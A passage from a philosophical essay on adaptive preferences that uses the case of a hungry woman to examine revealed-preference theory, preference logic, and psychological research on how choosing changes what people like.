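There is some support for that claim. Enoch cites the philosopher Rosa Terlazzo for the point that authors now use "adaptive preference" far more broadly than Elster did, and his own discussion extends to values and commitments to principles. This could be an objection to Engel, since an argument about the logic of preferring would not apply to writers who never meant preferring in the strict sense. But then readers who are told that a woman has an adaptive preference for small meals can't tell whether the writer means a ranking, a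 craving or a principle. Enoch warns that if a woman supports her community's practices out of principle, she "prefers" them only in a sense far from the everyday one.

A different objection is that the ranking is a fact about the woman's mind, so it is wrong to treat her as if circumstances alone determined what she did. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman holds that preferences, as economists use the concept, are total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank alternatives, which wants and wishes need not do. They are subjective because they rank the alternatives as the person understands them. They are total because they include everything that bears on her choice except her beliefs and constraints, which combine with her preferences to cause her to act.

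On this view, the hungry woman does prefer eating little to losing the wage, and this preference helps explain what she does. Engel can accept this, since her argument does not require the woman to have no preferences. Hausman's account even supports the first premise. It also implies that an observer can learn little about likes and dislikes from a ranking. A total evaluation includes the woman's affection for her husband, her fear of losing the house and any promise she has made, as well as how she feels about being hungry, so two women could rank the same options identically for very different reasons.

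People's reasons for choosing one bad option over another are sometimes disturbing. Suppose two parents can afford school fees for only one child. They have a son and a daughter of similar ability, and would send both if they could. They dislike all their options, but they send the boy because they think a girl's education matters less. Saying simply that they prefer to keep their daughter at home would be misleading. But poverty doesn't fully explain their choice either, since it doesn't explain why the girl is the one who stays at home.

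Circumstances can shape both a person and his options, as they may have done with these parents. Enoch comes close to missing this possibility. He says that when someone takes the best of several bad options, one can easily think of his preferences among them as entirely his own, because circumstances have shaped his options and not him. Asking the comparative question still reveals the problem, because the answer, "They prefer educating their son to educating their daughter", states exactly what is wrong. The bare sentence, without the comparison, hides it.

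Baber says that she would rank beatings above destitution, as Vasanti does, and that many comfortable people would too if they were honest. She is replying to those who might say that nobody in her right mind would rank them that way, so Vasanti's ranking must be a sign of damage. If people who have never been poor share the ranking, that is some reason to doubt that poverty produced it. But Baber offers only her own answer and a guess about other people's.

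Even the careful statement "she prefers A to B" may be too strong. Economists and logicians usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. Baber makes the same assumption about every possible state of affairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that in many everyday cases people neither have nor need complete preferences. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best does not need to rank the other four.

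A person in a forced tradeoff may have no ranking between the options she must choose from. Suppose the village woman cannot say whether hunger or her neighbours' contempt is worse. Let *A* be eating little and *B* be going out to work. We can test whether she is indifferent by improving *A* slightly, say by a bowl of rice a week, to get *A+*. She prefers *A+* to *A*. If she had been indifferent between *A* and *B*, she should now prefer *A+* to *B*, because a small gain breaks a tie. But she may be just as torn as before. In that case she was never indifferent between *A* and *B*, and she has no ranking between them.

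If she can't rank her options, she must still do something, and whatever she does will look like a preference. Even if she forms a ranking in the act of deciding, that ranking is a result of her decision and can't explain it. Incomparability doesn't weaken Engel's modest conclusion, since "she prefers A" is even more misleading if she doesn't rank A above any of her other options. But it is a problem for the repaired sentence, that she prefers eating little to going out to work, because an observer needs some evidence for it besides the fact that she eats little. The phrase "least bad option" also implies a ranking, so it doesn't fit someone who can't rank her options.

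### Does full information make adaptive preferences rare?

Baber goes much further than Engel. She argues that adaptive preferences occur but are probably rare among poor women. Her argument depends on her definition of preference, on which a person prefers *x* to *y* if she would choose *x* over *y* after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. A preference is therefore a disposition, and a person can be wrong about her own. A student who signs up for Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit may prefer Sanskrit.

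The definition has the attractive consequence that people can benefit from getting things they do not crave. Baber describes herself as a dieter who has trained herself out of craving bread and cheese. She would still eat them if they did not make her gain weight, so she still prefers them to vegetables and tofu. A treatment that let her eat cheese safely would make her better off than the loss of her craving has. In the same way, clean water can improve the lives of women who never longed for it. This gives a utilitarian an answer to Elster's puzzle about the fox. Excluding the fox from the grapes does reduce welfare, because it would still choose them if they came within reach.

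In Baber's telling, the fox later jumps for the grapes, which shows that it still wanted them. La Fontaine's fox never gets the chance, so his version leaves open whether its preferences have changed. Baber's example of people whose preferences did change is the hostages in a 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, who grew attached to their captors and turned down help from officials. By contrast, Baber says, the women Nussbaum describes took better options once they were convinced they could have them.

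A critic might suspect that Baber has made adaptive preferences rare by definition. Khader's third condition requires that the person might be persuaded to change her preference. A woman who accepts a subordinate place but would reject it once she learned how women live elsewhere may well meet this condition. But by Baber's definition she never had the preference, since she would choose differently with full information. Baber's definition therefore excludes many of the people who interest Khader.

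Baber's definition allows for some adaptive preferences, including those of the hostages. She also accepts that some women may know all the relevant facts and norms and still prefer to live by a code that subordinates them. How many such women there are is an empirical question. Her main evidence is surveys that asked women whether a husband is justified in hitting his wife in various situations. In Nigeria, the share who said he was fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013. In Benin it fell from 39 to 10 per cent over a similar period. Baber suggests that many of the women who said yes were reporting the local code and knew of no other, and that their answers changed as they learned about other ways of life.

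These figures are weak evidence because they compare a country's women at two dates, which does not show that any particular woman changed her mind or that information was the cause. Baber also cites a finding that secondary education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting wife-beating. But a richer household gives a woman more options as well as more information, so either could explain the pattern.

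Baber's use of "information" raises a further difficulty. For Vasanti, the information was the plain fact that her family would take her in, but in the surveys it includes familiarity with other moral codes. A woman who stops believing that wives should obey after seeing how other people live has learned something, but she also seems to have changed her values. Describing this only as a gain in information settles by definition what Baber and Nussbaum disagree about.

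Enoch doubts there is anything to gain by denying that adaptive preferences are real preferences. He says they are more than mistaken beliefs about what one prefers, because they function as preferences do. The student who has never heard of Sanskrit will keep enrolling in Spanish, and predicting her choices requires knowing how she ranks the courses she has heard of. Baber's definition suits a theory of what would be good for people but is less useful for explaining what they do now.

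Engel's argument does not depend on who is right about this. The hungry woman already knows what her husband earns and how much food it buys. She prefers eating little to losing the wage, and she would prefer enough dinner for both of them to either. This is true under Baber's definition, Hausman's account and the ordinary meaning of "prefer".

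## What a choice can and cannot reveal

A record of the hungry woman's meals can't show how she would rank a proper dinner for two. Economists have a formal theory of what can be inferred from such records, and they can use it to determine exactly how much of her ranking an observer has to learn from other sources.

### Choice functions and the weak axiom

A *choice function* *C* lists what a person would take from each menu she might face. *C*(*M*) is the set of options she is willing to take from menu *M*. It contains at least one member of *M* and nothing outside *M*. If *C*({tea, coffee}) = {tea}, she takes tea when she can have either.

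An observer can build a ranking from such a function. By the simplest method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, *x* is at least as good as *y* for a person if she takes *x* from some menu that also contains *y*:

*x R y* if and only if there is a menu *M* such that *x* ∈ *C*(*M*) and *y* ∈ *M*.

This is the revealed relation. She strictly prefers *x* to *y* if *x R y* holds and *y R x* does not.

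The relation is not much use if her choices go back and forth. Suppose she takes only tea from {tea, coffee} but only coffee from {tea, coffee, juice}. Each drink then counts as at least as good as the other, so the observer would have to call her indifferent, although she never treated them as a tie. The *weak axiom of revealed preference* excludes this pattern:

If *x* ∈ *C*(*M*) and *y* ∈ *M*, then for every menu *N* that contains both *x* and *y*, if *y* ∈ *C*(*N*), then *x* ∈ *C*(*N*).

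Under the axiom, if she is willing to take *x* when she could have *y*, she never takes *y* and rejects *x* when both are available. Anyone who always takes the highest available option in a fixed ranking obeys it.

### Two women with the same record

Let *a* be eating little and keeping the husband's wage, *b* eating enough and losing the wage, and *c* eating enough and keeping the wage. The hungry woman ranks *c* above *a* above *b*. Suppose a neighbour with the same income believes that wives deserve less food than their husbands. The neighbour ranks *a* above *c* above *b*, so she would eat little even if there were plenty.

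| Menu | The hungry woman takes | The neighbour takes |
|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *b*} | *a* | *a* |
| {*b*, *c*} | *c* | *c* |
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | *c* | *a* |

While their husbands earn too little, both women face {*a*, *b*} and both take *a*. Three options can be ranked in six ways without ties. Taking *a* from {*a*, *b*} excludes the three rankings that put *b* above *a*, but *c* can still be at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. Both women would take *c* from {*b*, *c*}, which would exclude only the ranking with *c* at the bottom. To tell them apart, an observer needs a menu that contains both *a* and *c*, such as {*a*, *b*, *c*}. A large enough rise in the husbands' wages would create this menu, because both women could then eat properly and either could still choose not to.

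The hungry woman dislikes both *a* and *b*, so she makes an adaptive choice by Engel's definition when she takes *a*. She also obeys the weak axiom. Her choices of *a* from the small menu and *c* from the large one are consistent, since *c* was not on the small menu. She would break the axiom if she took *b* from the large menu after rejecting it for *a* on the small one. The neighbour obeys the axiom too, so an observer can't find adaptive choices by looking for inconsistent ones. A person can break the axiom only by choosing from more than one menu, so someone who faces the same two bad options every day and always takes the same one will look consistent.

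All this assumes that the observer knows which options the person thinks she has. Kreitner stresses in *Anti-preferences* that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. An observer who knew that Vasanti's family would take her in, but not that she expected to be destitute if she left, would have inferred that she preferred living with a violent husband to living with her family.

### The missing zero point

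Suppose the wage rises and the hungry woman begins to eat properly. An observer can now infer that she ranks *c* above *a* and *a* above *b*, but not that she disliked *a*, because a graduate who takes the better of two good jobs and later moves to one she likes even more ranks her options in the same way.

Putting numbers on the ranking does not show whether the options are good or bad. A *utility function* *u* gives a higher number to a higher-ranked option. Utilities of 2 for *a* and 1 for *b* make both options look good, and utilities of −8 and −9 make both look bad, but either pair predicts that she will take *a*.

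When the numbers represent only an order, we can replace *u* with *f*(*u*) for any strictly increasing function *f*, because larger numbers stay larger. Subtracting 10 turns utilities of 2 and 1 into −8 and −9, while raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power *u* makes every utility positive. Since we can make the utilities negative or positive without changing any prediction, a minus sign can't mean that she dislikes the option.

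Choices among gambles reveal more. Suppose the hungry woman is indifferent between *a* for certain and a gamble with a 1 in 4 chance of *c* and a 3 in 4 chance of *b*. If we set *u*(*b*) = 0 and *u*(*c*) = 1, then

*u*(*a*) = ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0 = 0.25.

So *a* is a quarter of the way up from *b* to *c*. A ranking alone would not show how far apart the options are. We also cannot use every transformation that keeps the utilities in order. Squaring them, for example, would lower *u*(*a*) to 0.0625 but leave the gamble worth 0.25, so we would wrongly predict that she would gamble. In general, an expected-utility representation stays the same only if we replace *u* with α*u* + β, where α is positive.

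But β can be any number. If we subtract 10 from every utility, *b* has −10, *a* has −9.75 and *c* has −9. The gamble is now worth ¼ × (−9) + ¾ × (−10) = −9.75, which still equals the utility of *a*. The constant makes no difference because the probabilities add up to 1. Similarly, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two rooms is warmer or whether one temperature gap is twice another, but it does change where zero is.

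Some theories do include a zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky treat outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. But if the reference point is what a person is used to, the hungry woman's usual small meal has a value of zero even if she minds it.

An observer therefore needs either a reference option or a judgement from outside the choice data, perhaps based on what she says about being hungry, to say that she finds an option undesirable. An observer who uses a reference option has to justify it, because eating little is better than starving and worse than eating well, and her choices do not determine which comparison is right.

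### What a menu is worth

People also make choices that change their menus, for example by moving to a town or joining a food scheme. If a menu matters to a person only for what she will take from it, its value is the utility of its best option:

*V*(*M*) = max *u*(*x*), for *x* in *M*.

For the hungry woman, {*a*, *b*} is worth *u*(*a*) and {*a*, *b*, *c*} is worth *u*(*c*), which is higher. She would give something up to add *c*, such as a day to walk and register for the food scheme. For the neighbour, both menus are worth *u*(*a*), so she would give up nothing. The walk could therefore distinguish the two women before either was served a full meal. Staying at home would be weaker evidence, since a woman might want the food but be unable to spare the day, or doubt that the food would arrive.

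Paying to leave a menu altogether reveals more. Let *r* be leaving for the town, including the cost of the journey. If the woman would rather have *r* than choose from *M*, then *u*(*r*) > *V*(*M*). Since *V*(*M*) is the utility of the best option in *M*, this single act shows that she ranks *r* above every option in *M*. An experiment can provide a similar comparison by letting people decline to choose.

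Paying to leave a menu doesn't show that the menu is bad in itself. A rich man who pays to move from a good hotel to a better one ranks his new room above everything in the old hotel. The observer still has to decide whether *r* marks the line between desirable and undesirable.

The formula for *V* has limits too. It implies that an extra option never makes a menu worse, yet someone trying to stop drinking may pay to keep alcohol out of the house. It also ignores any value in having options that people don't take. This value comes up in a debate about how to measure freedom, where some writers fear that adaptive preferences make people look freer than they are. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* argues that a person's all-things-considered preferences still contain information about whether having an option helps her express herself.

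### "Good" and "bad" in preference logic

If choices reveal only which options are better than others, perhaps we can define "good" and "bad" by "better". Albert Brogan claimed in *The Fundamental Value Universal* (1919) that goodness and badness are "certainly definable by betterness". Sven Ove Hansson addressed the problem in *Defining “good” and “bad” in terms of “better”* (1990), and later developed formal models in which such definitions do not require a complete ranking.

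In preference logic, the study of the formal structure of rankings, *p* ≻ *q* means "*p* is better than *q*", *p* ∼ *q* means "*p* and *q* are equally good", and ¬*p* means "not *p*".

- **By negation:** *p* is good if *p* ≻ ¬*p*, and bad if ¬*p* ≻ *p*. Rain is bad for a picnic if no rain would be better.
- **By a neutral state:** *p* is good if there is some *q* such that *p* ≻ *q* and *q* ∼ ¬*q*. It is bad if there is some *q* such that *q* ≻ *p* and *q* ∼ ¬*q*.

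Brogan proposed the definition by negation. The definition by a neutral state comes from the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa.

If we apply the definition by negation only to the options the hungry woman has, eating little counts as good. On the menu {*a*, *b*}, not eating little means eating enough and losing the wage, and she prefers *a* to that. In the same way, the less bad of any two options would count as good. To avoid this strange result, "not eating little" must also cover possibilities that are closed to her, such as *c*, and her choices from {*a*, *b*} don't show how she ranks those.

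Defining a bad state as one ranked below a neutral state avoids this problem. Suppose the woman doesn't care whether the number of pebbles in the river is odd or even. If she ranks the number being odd above going hungry, then going hungry is bad. But she will never have to choose between those two, so an observer would have to ask her how she ranks them.

Some philosophers doubt that "good" can be defined in terms of "better". Gustafsson (2016), in *Still Not 'Good' in Terms of 'Better'*, objects that earlier definitions rule out reasonable theories of value merely by how they define the words, and replies to Erik Carlson's newer attempt to avoid this. For example, if every state of affairs is at least slightly good or slightly bad, there are no neutral states, and by Chisholm and Sosa's definition nothing is good or bad. Philosophers also disagree about whether "better" implies any value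 in the things compared. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2023), in *Detaching Betterness From Value*, offers examples in which one thing seems better than another without being good.

### Two meanings of "context-dependent"

The claim that preferences depend on context can mean two things. It can mean that a preference always relates one option to another, which is Engel's first premise. It can also mean *menu dependence*, in which adding or removing a third option changes how someone ranks the other two. Engel's argument does not require menu dependence, since the hungry woman ranks *c* above *a* above *b* whichever of them she can have.

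Sen's examples show what menu dependence looks like. A polite dinner guest can have the last apple in the basket or nothing, and takes nothing. If the basket also held an orange, she would take the apple:

*C*({apple, nothing}) = {nothing}

*C*({apple, nothing, orange}) = {apple}

She breaks the weak axiom because she first takes nothing rather than the apple, then takes the apple when she could still take nothing. Her choices make sense, though, because she likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last piece of fruit.

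In another example, a friend invites a visitor to stay for tea, and the visitor prefers that to going home. On his next visit, the friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he leaves in a hurry. He could have stayed for tea or gone home both times, but the second time he learned something about his friend from the offer of cocaine. This differs from the apple example, where the apple matters because of its place on the menu.

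Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as a person's objectives, values or norms. A guest might decline an apple when it is the last piece of fruit but take one when an orange would be left. Her choices are inconsistent if we describe her options only as "apple" and "nothing", but they are consistent if we distinguish taking the last piece of fruit from taking an apple and leaving an orange. An observer has to know about her manners to see that this distinction matters.

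Redescribing options like this can go too far. If every change of menu makes every option a new one, no option ever appears on two menus, and nobody can violate the weak axiom. An option should count as new only if the change of menu affects something the person cares about. The guest's case meets this condition, and the hungry woman's choices are consistent without redescription.

### When the comparison changes the judgement

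So far the hungry woman has had a settled view of each option before she compares them. Jian (2025), in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, argues that comparing things can distort how people evaluate them. Psychologists have found a contrast effect, in which having one object in mind can push people's judgement of another in the opposite direction. A buyer who compares a Jaguar with a very cheap Kia may think the Jaguar is expensive enough to be a status symbol, although he would not think so if he considered it alone.

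Jian's main example is Chad, who must choose between a dull but stable marriage and a new relationship. When he considers each option alone, he finds the marriage appealing but not the new relationship. But whenever he compares them, the dullness of the marriage makes the new partner seem charmingly quirky, so he leaves his wife. Once the marriage is over, the new partner no longer seems charming because the contrast is gone.

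Chad's choices need not reveal that anything has gone wrong. Jian adds a third option, losing both partners. When Chad compares the three, he ranks the new relationship first, the marriage second and losing both last. This order is complete and consistent, so an economist who saw only his choices would find nothing to question.

Jian considers two replies from those who base rational choice on comparisons. They could count only comparisons that rest on accurate judgements, but then the "rational" choice might make no sense to Chad when he has to make it. Or they could say that his choice is rational because it fits how things look to him. Jian accepts that it may be rational in that sense but thinks it still rests on a worse judgement and is more likely to disappoint him. The argument covers people who choose once, between certain outcomes, and do not foresee how they will feel afterwards.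 Jian does not claim that judging each option alone is free from error.

If this is right, a very bad alternative could make a bad option feel good. A woman who has just imagined her family on the street might feel real warmth towards her small dinner, but that warmth might fade once the fear has passed. Whether she is making an adaptive choice, by Engel's definition, would then depend on when we ask her. This extends Jian's argument beyond the case of Chad, who likes one of his options when he considers it alone.

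On a rival view, people are often right to let the menu of options influence them. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, point out that a menu can contain information about what else exists. In one experiment they describe, students proposed salaries for two job candidates who programmed in a made-up computer language. One had better grades and had written 10 programs, while the other had written 70. The candidate with better grades got higher offers from students who saw only one candidate, but the more experienced candidate got higher offers from students who saw both.

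The students who showed this apparent reversal of preference had no idea whether 10 programs was a lot. Those who saw different candidates made different estimates of how much experience applicants usually had. When the researchers gave these estimates to other students, who each assessed only one candidate, the same pattern of salaries appeared. The estimates alone were therefore enough to produce the reversal, without any distortion from seeing the candidates side by side.

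The experiment does not refute Jian, because its students knew nothing about the language, whereas Chad knows his own marriage well. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by giving people full information and seeing whether the contrast remains. McKenzie and colleagues also report a study of how adding a third product changes people's choices between two others, in which inference accounted for most, but not all, of the effect.

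The hungry woman already knows what hunger is like, but she may use the options she is offered to judge what else is possible. McKenzie and colleagues warn that even sensible inferences go wrong when the options are unrepresentative and people don't realise it. If every employer a woman has met pays women less than men for heavier work, she may reasonably conclude that all employers do, and stop looking for a better job even though one exists in the next town.

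## Adaptive choices, beliefs, desires and values

A woman who has stopped looking for a better job because she thinks every employer underpays women has two problems: the low pay and her mistake about the alternatives. A good job in the next town won't help her until she hears about it. Engel wants terms that keep such problems apart, and divides what other writers call adaptive preferences into four states:

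- An *adaptive choice*, as before, is a choice among options that the person sees as undesirable.
- An *adaptive belief* is a factual error, formed in bad conditions, that supports behaviour harmful to the believer.
- An *adaptive desire* is a want, formed in bad conditions, for something incompatible with flourishing.
- An *adaptive value* is a commitment with the same origin and effect as an adaptive desire, but central to the person's sense of meaning or of who she is.

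### Four reasons for a small meal

An adaptive choice, belief, desire or value could each explain why the hungry woman eats so little. In the case as described so far, she makes an adaptive choice. The house does not have enough food for two, and she would eat properly if her husband's wage rose or a food scheme reached the village. She would not have to give up anything she cares about or be persuaded of anything, and she would learn nothing new from a talk on nutrition.

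Now suppose the house has plenty of food and she still eats little. She may think women's bodies need very little food, perhaps because she grew up in a home where the women never got more. A nurse she trusts might correct this belief in an afternoon. Giving up a false belief is usually easier than giving up something one loves, but it can still hurt. If she has fed her daughters as little because of the same belief, she will have to think about what that did to them.

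An adaptive belief has to be a mistake about facts. A woman who thinks wives *need* less food is wrong about their bodies, and a nurse can show her the evidence. A woman who thinks wives *deserve* less may know how much food an adult needs, and she could learn all about women who live by a different code and still conclude that they are behaving badly.

She may instead want her neighbours to see her as a good wife, and in her village good wives are expected to eat last and least. Wanting a good reputation is harmless in most places, but here that expectation brings it into conflict with flourishing. If she eats more and nothing else changes, she loses her reputation. She would eat more if the neighbours changed their standards, if she could earn their respect in some other way, or if she came to care less about their opinion.

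Her choice is hardest to change when self-denial is part of who she is. She eats little even when alone, and would think less of herself if she didn't. More food, better information and kinder neighbours would not change her commitment. She might revise it herself over the years, or find another way to live by it, such as giving others her time instead of her food. But she could lose her sense of what her life has been for.

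Engel warns that some of these values are sacred. Psychologists call a value sacred when a person refuses to trade it for money, comfort or other ordinary goods. A charity that offered to pay this woman to eat properly might insult her and make her more committed to fasting. She would welcome the same payment if she were merely short of food.

How great the loss seems may also depend on when we ask. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person when judged from one time in her life but unobjectionable from another, because some experiences transform people. A woman who has built forty years of marriage on self-denial might dread giving it up, yet two years after doing so she might wonder why she waited so long.

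### Khader's classes

Khader's classification of adaptive preferences is close to Engel's, and the hungry woman's four possible reasons fit both.

| Why she eats little | Engel's term | Khader's class |
|---|---|---|
| There is not enough food for two | Adaptive choice | Forced tradeoff |
| She thinks women need little food | Adaptive belief | Factual misperception |
| She wants to be seen as a good wife | Adaptive desire | Selective value distortion |
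| Self-denial is part of who she is | Adaptive value | Paradigm case |

In selective value distortion, bad conditions have distorted what a person values in only part of her life. The woman who goes hungry for the sake of her reputation may still insist on her share of an inheritance. In the paradigm case, which people usually picture when they hear "adaptive preference", a person has come to endorse her own deprivation.

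Some of Engel's categories match Khader's only roughly. The man who must sell one of two large houses makes an adaptive choice but does not face a forced tradeoff. Engel's distinction between desires and values also differs from Khader's distinction between selective distortion and the paradigm case. A woman might demand an equal say over money and her daughters' schooling, yet regard going hungry as a sacred duty. Her distortion is selective, but Engel would call the commitment a value because it is central to who she is.

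Observers can also easily see the paradigm case of adaptive preference where it doesn't exist. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) cites Khader's warning that an outsider may wrongly conclude that women who place little value on education feel inferior. These women often compare themselves with their peers in ways that show a clear sense of their own worth.

### The dispute over the label

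Khader and Engel can agree about what the woman in the poor household is doing but disagree about what to call it. Khader counts her forced tradeoff as a kind of adaptive preference. This broad label is useful in practice because aid workers can use it to identify a person who seems to accept her deprivation, and whose situation should be examined more closely, before anyone knows why she accepts it.

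Engel's argument for dropping the term "preference" applies to beliefs as well as choices. A woman's belief that women need little food is not a ranking of options, and a nurse can correct it without changing any of the woman's desires, since she already wanted to be healthy.

Audra Jenson's thesis, *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs*, would exclude the poor woman's choice from the category, partly because forced tradeoffs call for different kinds of intervention. But Jenson's own definition, which requires a psychological trait that leads to irrational or uninformed decisions, may exclude too much. The woman who wants a good name knows what her small meals do to her and gets the respect she wants. It is hard to call her uninformed, and we would need a further argument to call her irrational.

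Some of the disagreement comes from two different uses of the label "adaptive preference". Jessica Begon, in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), distinguishes *well-being adaptive* preferences, which are a poor guide to a person's own interests, from *justice adaptive* preferences, which are a poor guide to what she is entitled to. The fox's dislike of grapes is only well-being adaptive, because he would be better off wanting and getting them but has no right to them. A kidnap victim who no longer wants to be free has a preference that is adaptive in both ways.

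Begon applies the distinction to Sen's figures from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. Widows had higher rates of malnutrition than widowers, yet only 2.5 per cent of the widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5 per cent of the widowers. A government that gave medical care to those who complained most would have treated the men first.

Some of those widows may have been deceiving themselves. Others may have gone hungry because they cared more about their children than about themselves, or because they expected well-fed children to look after them later. Such a decision could serve a widow's interests quite well in her circumstances. But it would not justify giving widows less medical care, so Begon classes the preference behind it as justice adaptive but not well-being adaptive. A government can then disregard the preference without calling the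 widow irrational.

Begon identifies justice-adaptive preferences by asking whether people formed them without a basic level of the opportunities that a flourishing life requires. Unlike a monk who gave up a comfortable life, a woman who has never had any comforts doesn't know what she is rejecting, so her indifference to them is poor evidence about what people need. Nussbaum instead excludes preferences for the wrong things. Begon fears that this makes Nussbaum's argument circular, because people would have a say about which opportunities are essential only if they already valued the ones on her list.

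Begon's test suits an official deciding what everyone should be able to have, but it is less useful for explaining why a particular woman eats little. If the hungry woman grew up without enough food, her attitude to small meals could be justice adaptive whichever of the four reasons she has. Begon also writes of the widows' "preference for malnourishment", including widows who may simply be putting their children first. Engel objects to this kind of phrase because it leaves out what they prefer malnourishment to.

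In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), Dale Dorsey defends the more sweeping view that the label "adaptive preference" explains nothing of moral importance. He argues that when an adaptive preference is a problem, some other moral consideration explains why. The hungry woman's case supports him, because the problem with her situation is her hunger. Adaptation also often does good, as in Nussbaum's own example of an adult who no longer hopes to be the best opera singer in the world.

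*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some adaptive preferences involve a distinctive mistake. A driver with a long commute ranks fuel economy above an elegant interior, then finds that he can't get the economical car. He now has a good reason to buy the car with the elegant interior, but no reason to decide that fuel economy matters less, because his commute is as long as before. Similarly, the fox in the fable has no reason to believe the grapes are sour just because he can't reach them.

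This reply relies on a distinction between two thoughts the hungry woman might have. If she thinks "There isn't enough for two, so I had better eat little", she is treating scarcity as a reason for acting, which it is, but if she thinks "There isn't enough for two, so women can't need much", she is treating it as evidence about women's bodies. The reply does not obviously cover a woman who learned self-denial from her mother and never wanted anything else. She has not altered her reasons to suit her options, so something else must explain why her commitment is a problem, if it is one. Dorsey's argument seems stronger on that case.

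Enoch offers another explanation of why adaptation might matter. He argues that adaptive preferences lack full autonomy when injustice has causally shaped them. On this view, if a drought gave one woman a taste for small meals and an unjust law gave another the same taste, only the second would have an autonomy deficit, though both would need the same amount of food.

### Liking what one has chosen

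Making a forced choice can change what a person prefers. If the hungry woman came to prefer her small meals to a proper dinner for two, she would have an adaptive preference in Enoch's sense. Psychologists have not tested this case, but they have studied for decades whether people come to like what they have chosen.

In the standard design, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of objects, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically, the chosen object's rating rises and the rejected one's falls, which researchers call spreading. One explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes don't fit together. The good points of the rejected object and the bad points of the chosen one make a person uneasy, so she revises her opinion of both.

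Most of these experiments offered people things they liked, but *Free choice and cognitive dissonance revisited* (Shultz, Léveillé and Lepper, 1999) also had 13-year-olds choose between posters they had rated poorly. After a difficult choice between posters they had rated highly, the children thought much less of the one they had turned down, whereas after a difficult choice between poorly rated posters, they thought much better of the one they had taken. A computer model of dissonance had predicted both results.

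Shultz saw the effect as a way of coping. In Comeau's *Choosing the lesser evil*, a report for McGill University's newspaper, he says that without it "people would be miserable much of the time", especially after decisions they can't reverse. After a reversible decision, people can choose better next time. The hungry woman decides again every day, but always between the same two options, so she can't choose better until they change. The study itself mentions a similar group, people on low incomes who have to buy poor-quality goods.

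In 2010 Chen and Risen cast doubt on these findings by criticizing the whole design. They pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that spreading can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a boy's ratings vary a little from day to day. On Monday he gives two posters 5 out of 10 each, though on average he would give one 6 and the other 4. When he has to choose, he takes the one he really likes better. On Friday he rates them 6 and 4. The chosen poster's rating has gone up and the rejected one's has gone down, but he likes each as much as he did before.

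Testing more children does not remove this error. The researchers use the children's own choices to sort the posters into "chosen" and "rejected", and those choices contain information that the first ratings did not capture. Selinger and Tapp (2018), in *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm*, compare the simplest form of the mistake to the Monty Hall problem. In that puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Many people think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize, because they ignore the information in the host's choice of door. Chen and Risen also found spreading when people had evaluated the objects twice before choosing, so choosing could not have caused it.

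The problem could even produce the difference between good and bad posters. When a child gives a poster a very low score, it may be partly because he was unusually harsh that day, so he will tend to score it higher next time. Similarly, a very high score will tend to fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this drift moves scores 1 point towards the middle, and that sorting the posters by choice adds 1 point to the chosen poster and takes 1 from the rejected one.

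| Pair | Change in the chosen poster | Change in the rejected poster |
|---|---|---|
| Two bad posters | +1 + 1 = +2 | +1 − 1 = 0 |
| Two good posters | −1 + 1 = 0 | −1 − 1 = −2 |

The child's rating of the bad poster he chose rises and his rating of the good poster he rejected falls, as Shultz and colleagues found, although his liking for both is unchanged. Average ratings alone would therefore be weak evidence that children come to like the lesser evil more, though this does not prove that their finding was an error.

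Researchers then redesigned the experiments to remove the flaw. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 of the corrected studies, with 2,191 participants. They found an overall effect of *d* = 0.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that selective publication explained it. *d* measures a difference in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. So choosing seems to modestly change how much people like things, but we can't tell from this overall average whether the effect is stronger for options people dislike.

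Other experiments support the same conclusion by different methods. Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010) found that children's and monkeys' preferences changed after they chose between two items, but not when the experimenters gave them no choice. If the same holds for food, a woman who serves herself a small portion may be more likely to come to like it than one whose mother-in-law serves her.

People may also learn what they like by watching what they do. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* lists this idea, called self-perception theory, as a rival to cognitive dissonance. Johansson (2013) gives it some support with an experiment on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has secretly swapped their chosen option for the one they rejected. He concludes that choices can affect later preferences. After years of small meals, the hungry woman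 might decide that she has never had much of an appetite. She would then be making the same mistake as the onlooker, inferring a preference from something she did for lack of a better option.

Even so, a rise in liking may be too small to give her an adaptive preference. The poster experiments compare the chosen option with the rejected one, and in her case the chosen option is eating little and the rejected one is losing the wage. If she comes to like small meals more, she will prefer them to losing the wage by a wider margin, but she may still rank the proper dinner above both. She may also still dislike small meals, just as a child whose rating of a poster rises from 2 to 3 out of 10 would still rather not hang it on his wall.

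### Growing content and coming to prefer

People can also stop minding a bad situation they never chose. People with a disease or disability tend to rate life with it as better than healthy people imagine, a pattern known as the disability paradox. Polly Mitchell, in *Adaptive Preferences, Adapted Preferences* (2018), thinks the best explanation is *hedonic adaptation*, the tendency to get used to good or bad circumstances fairly quickly.

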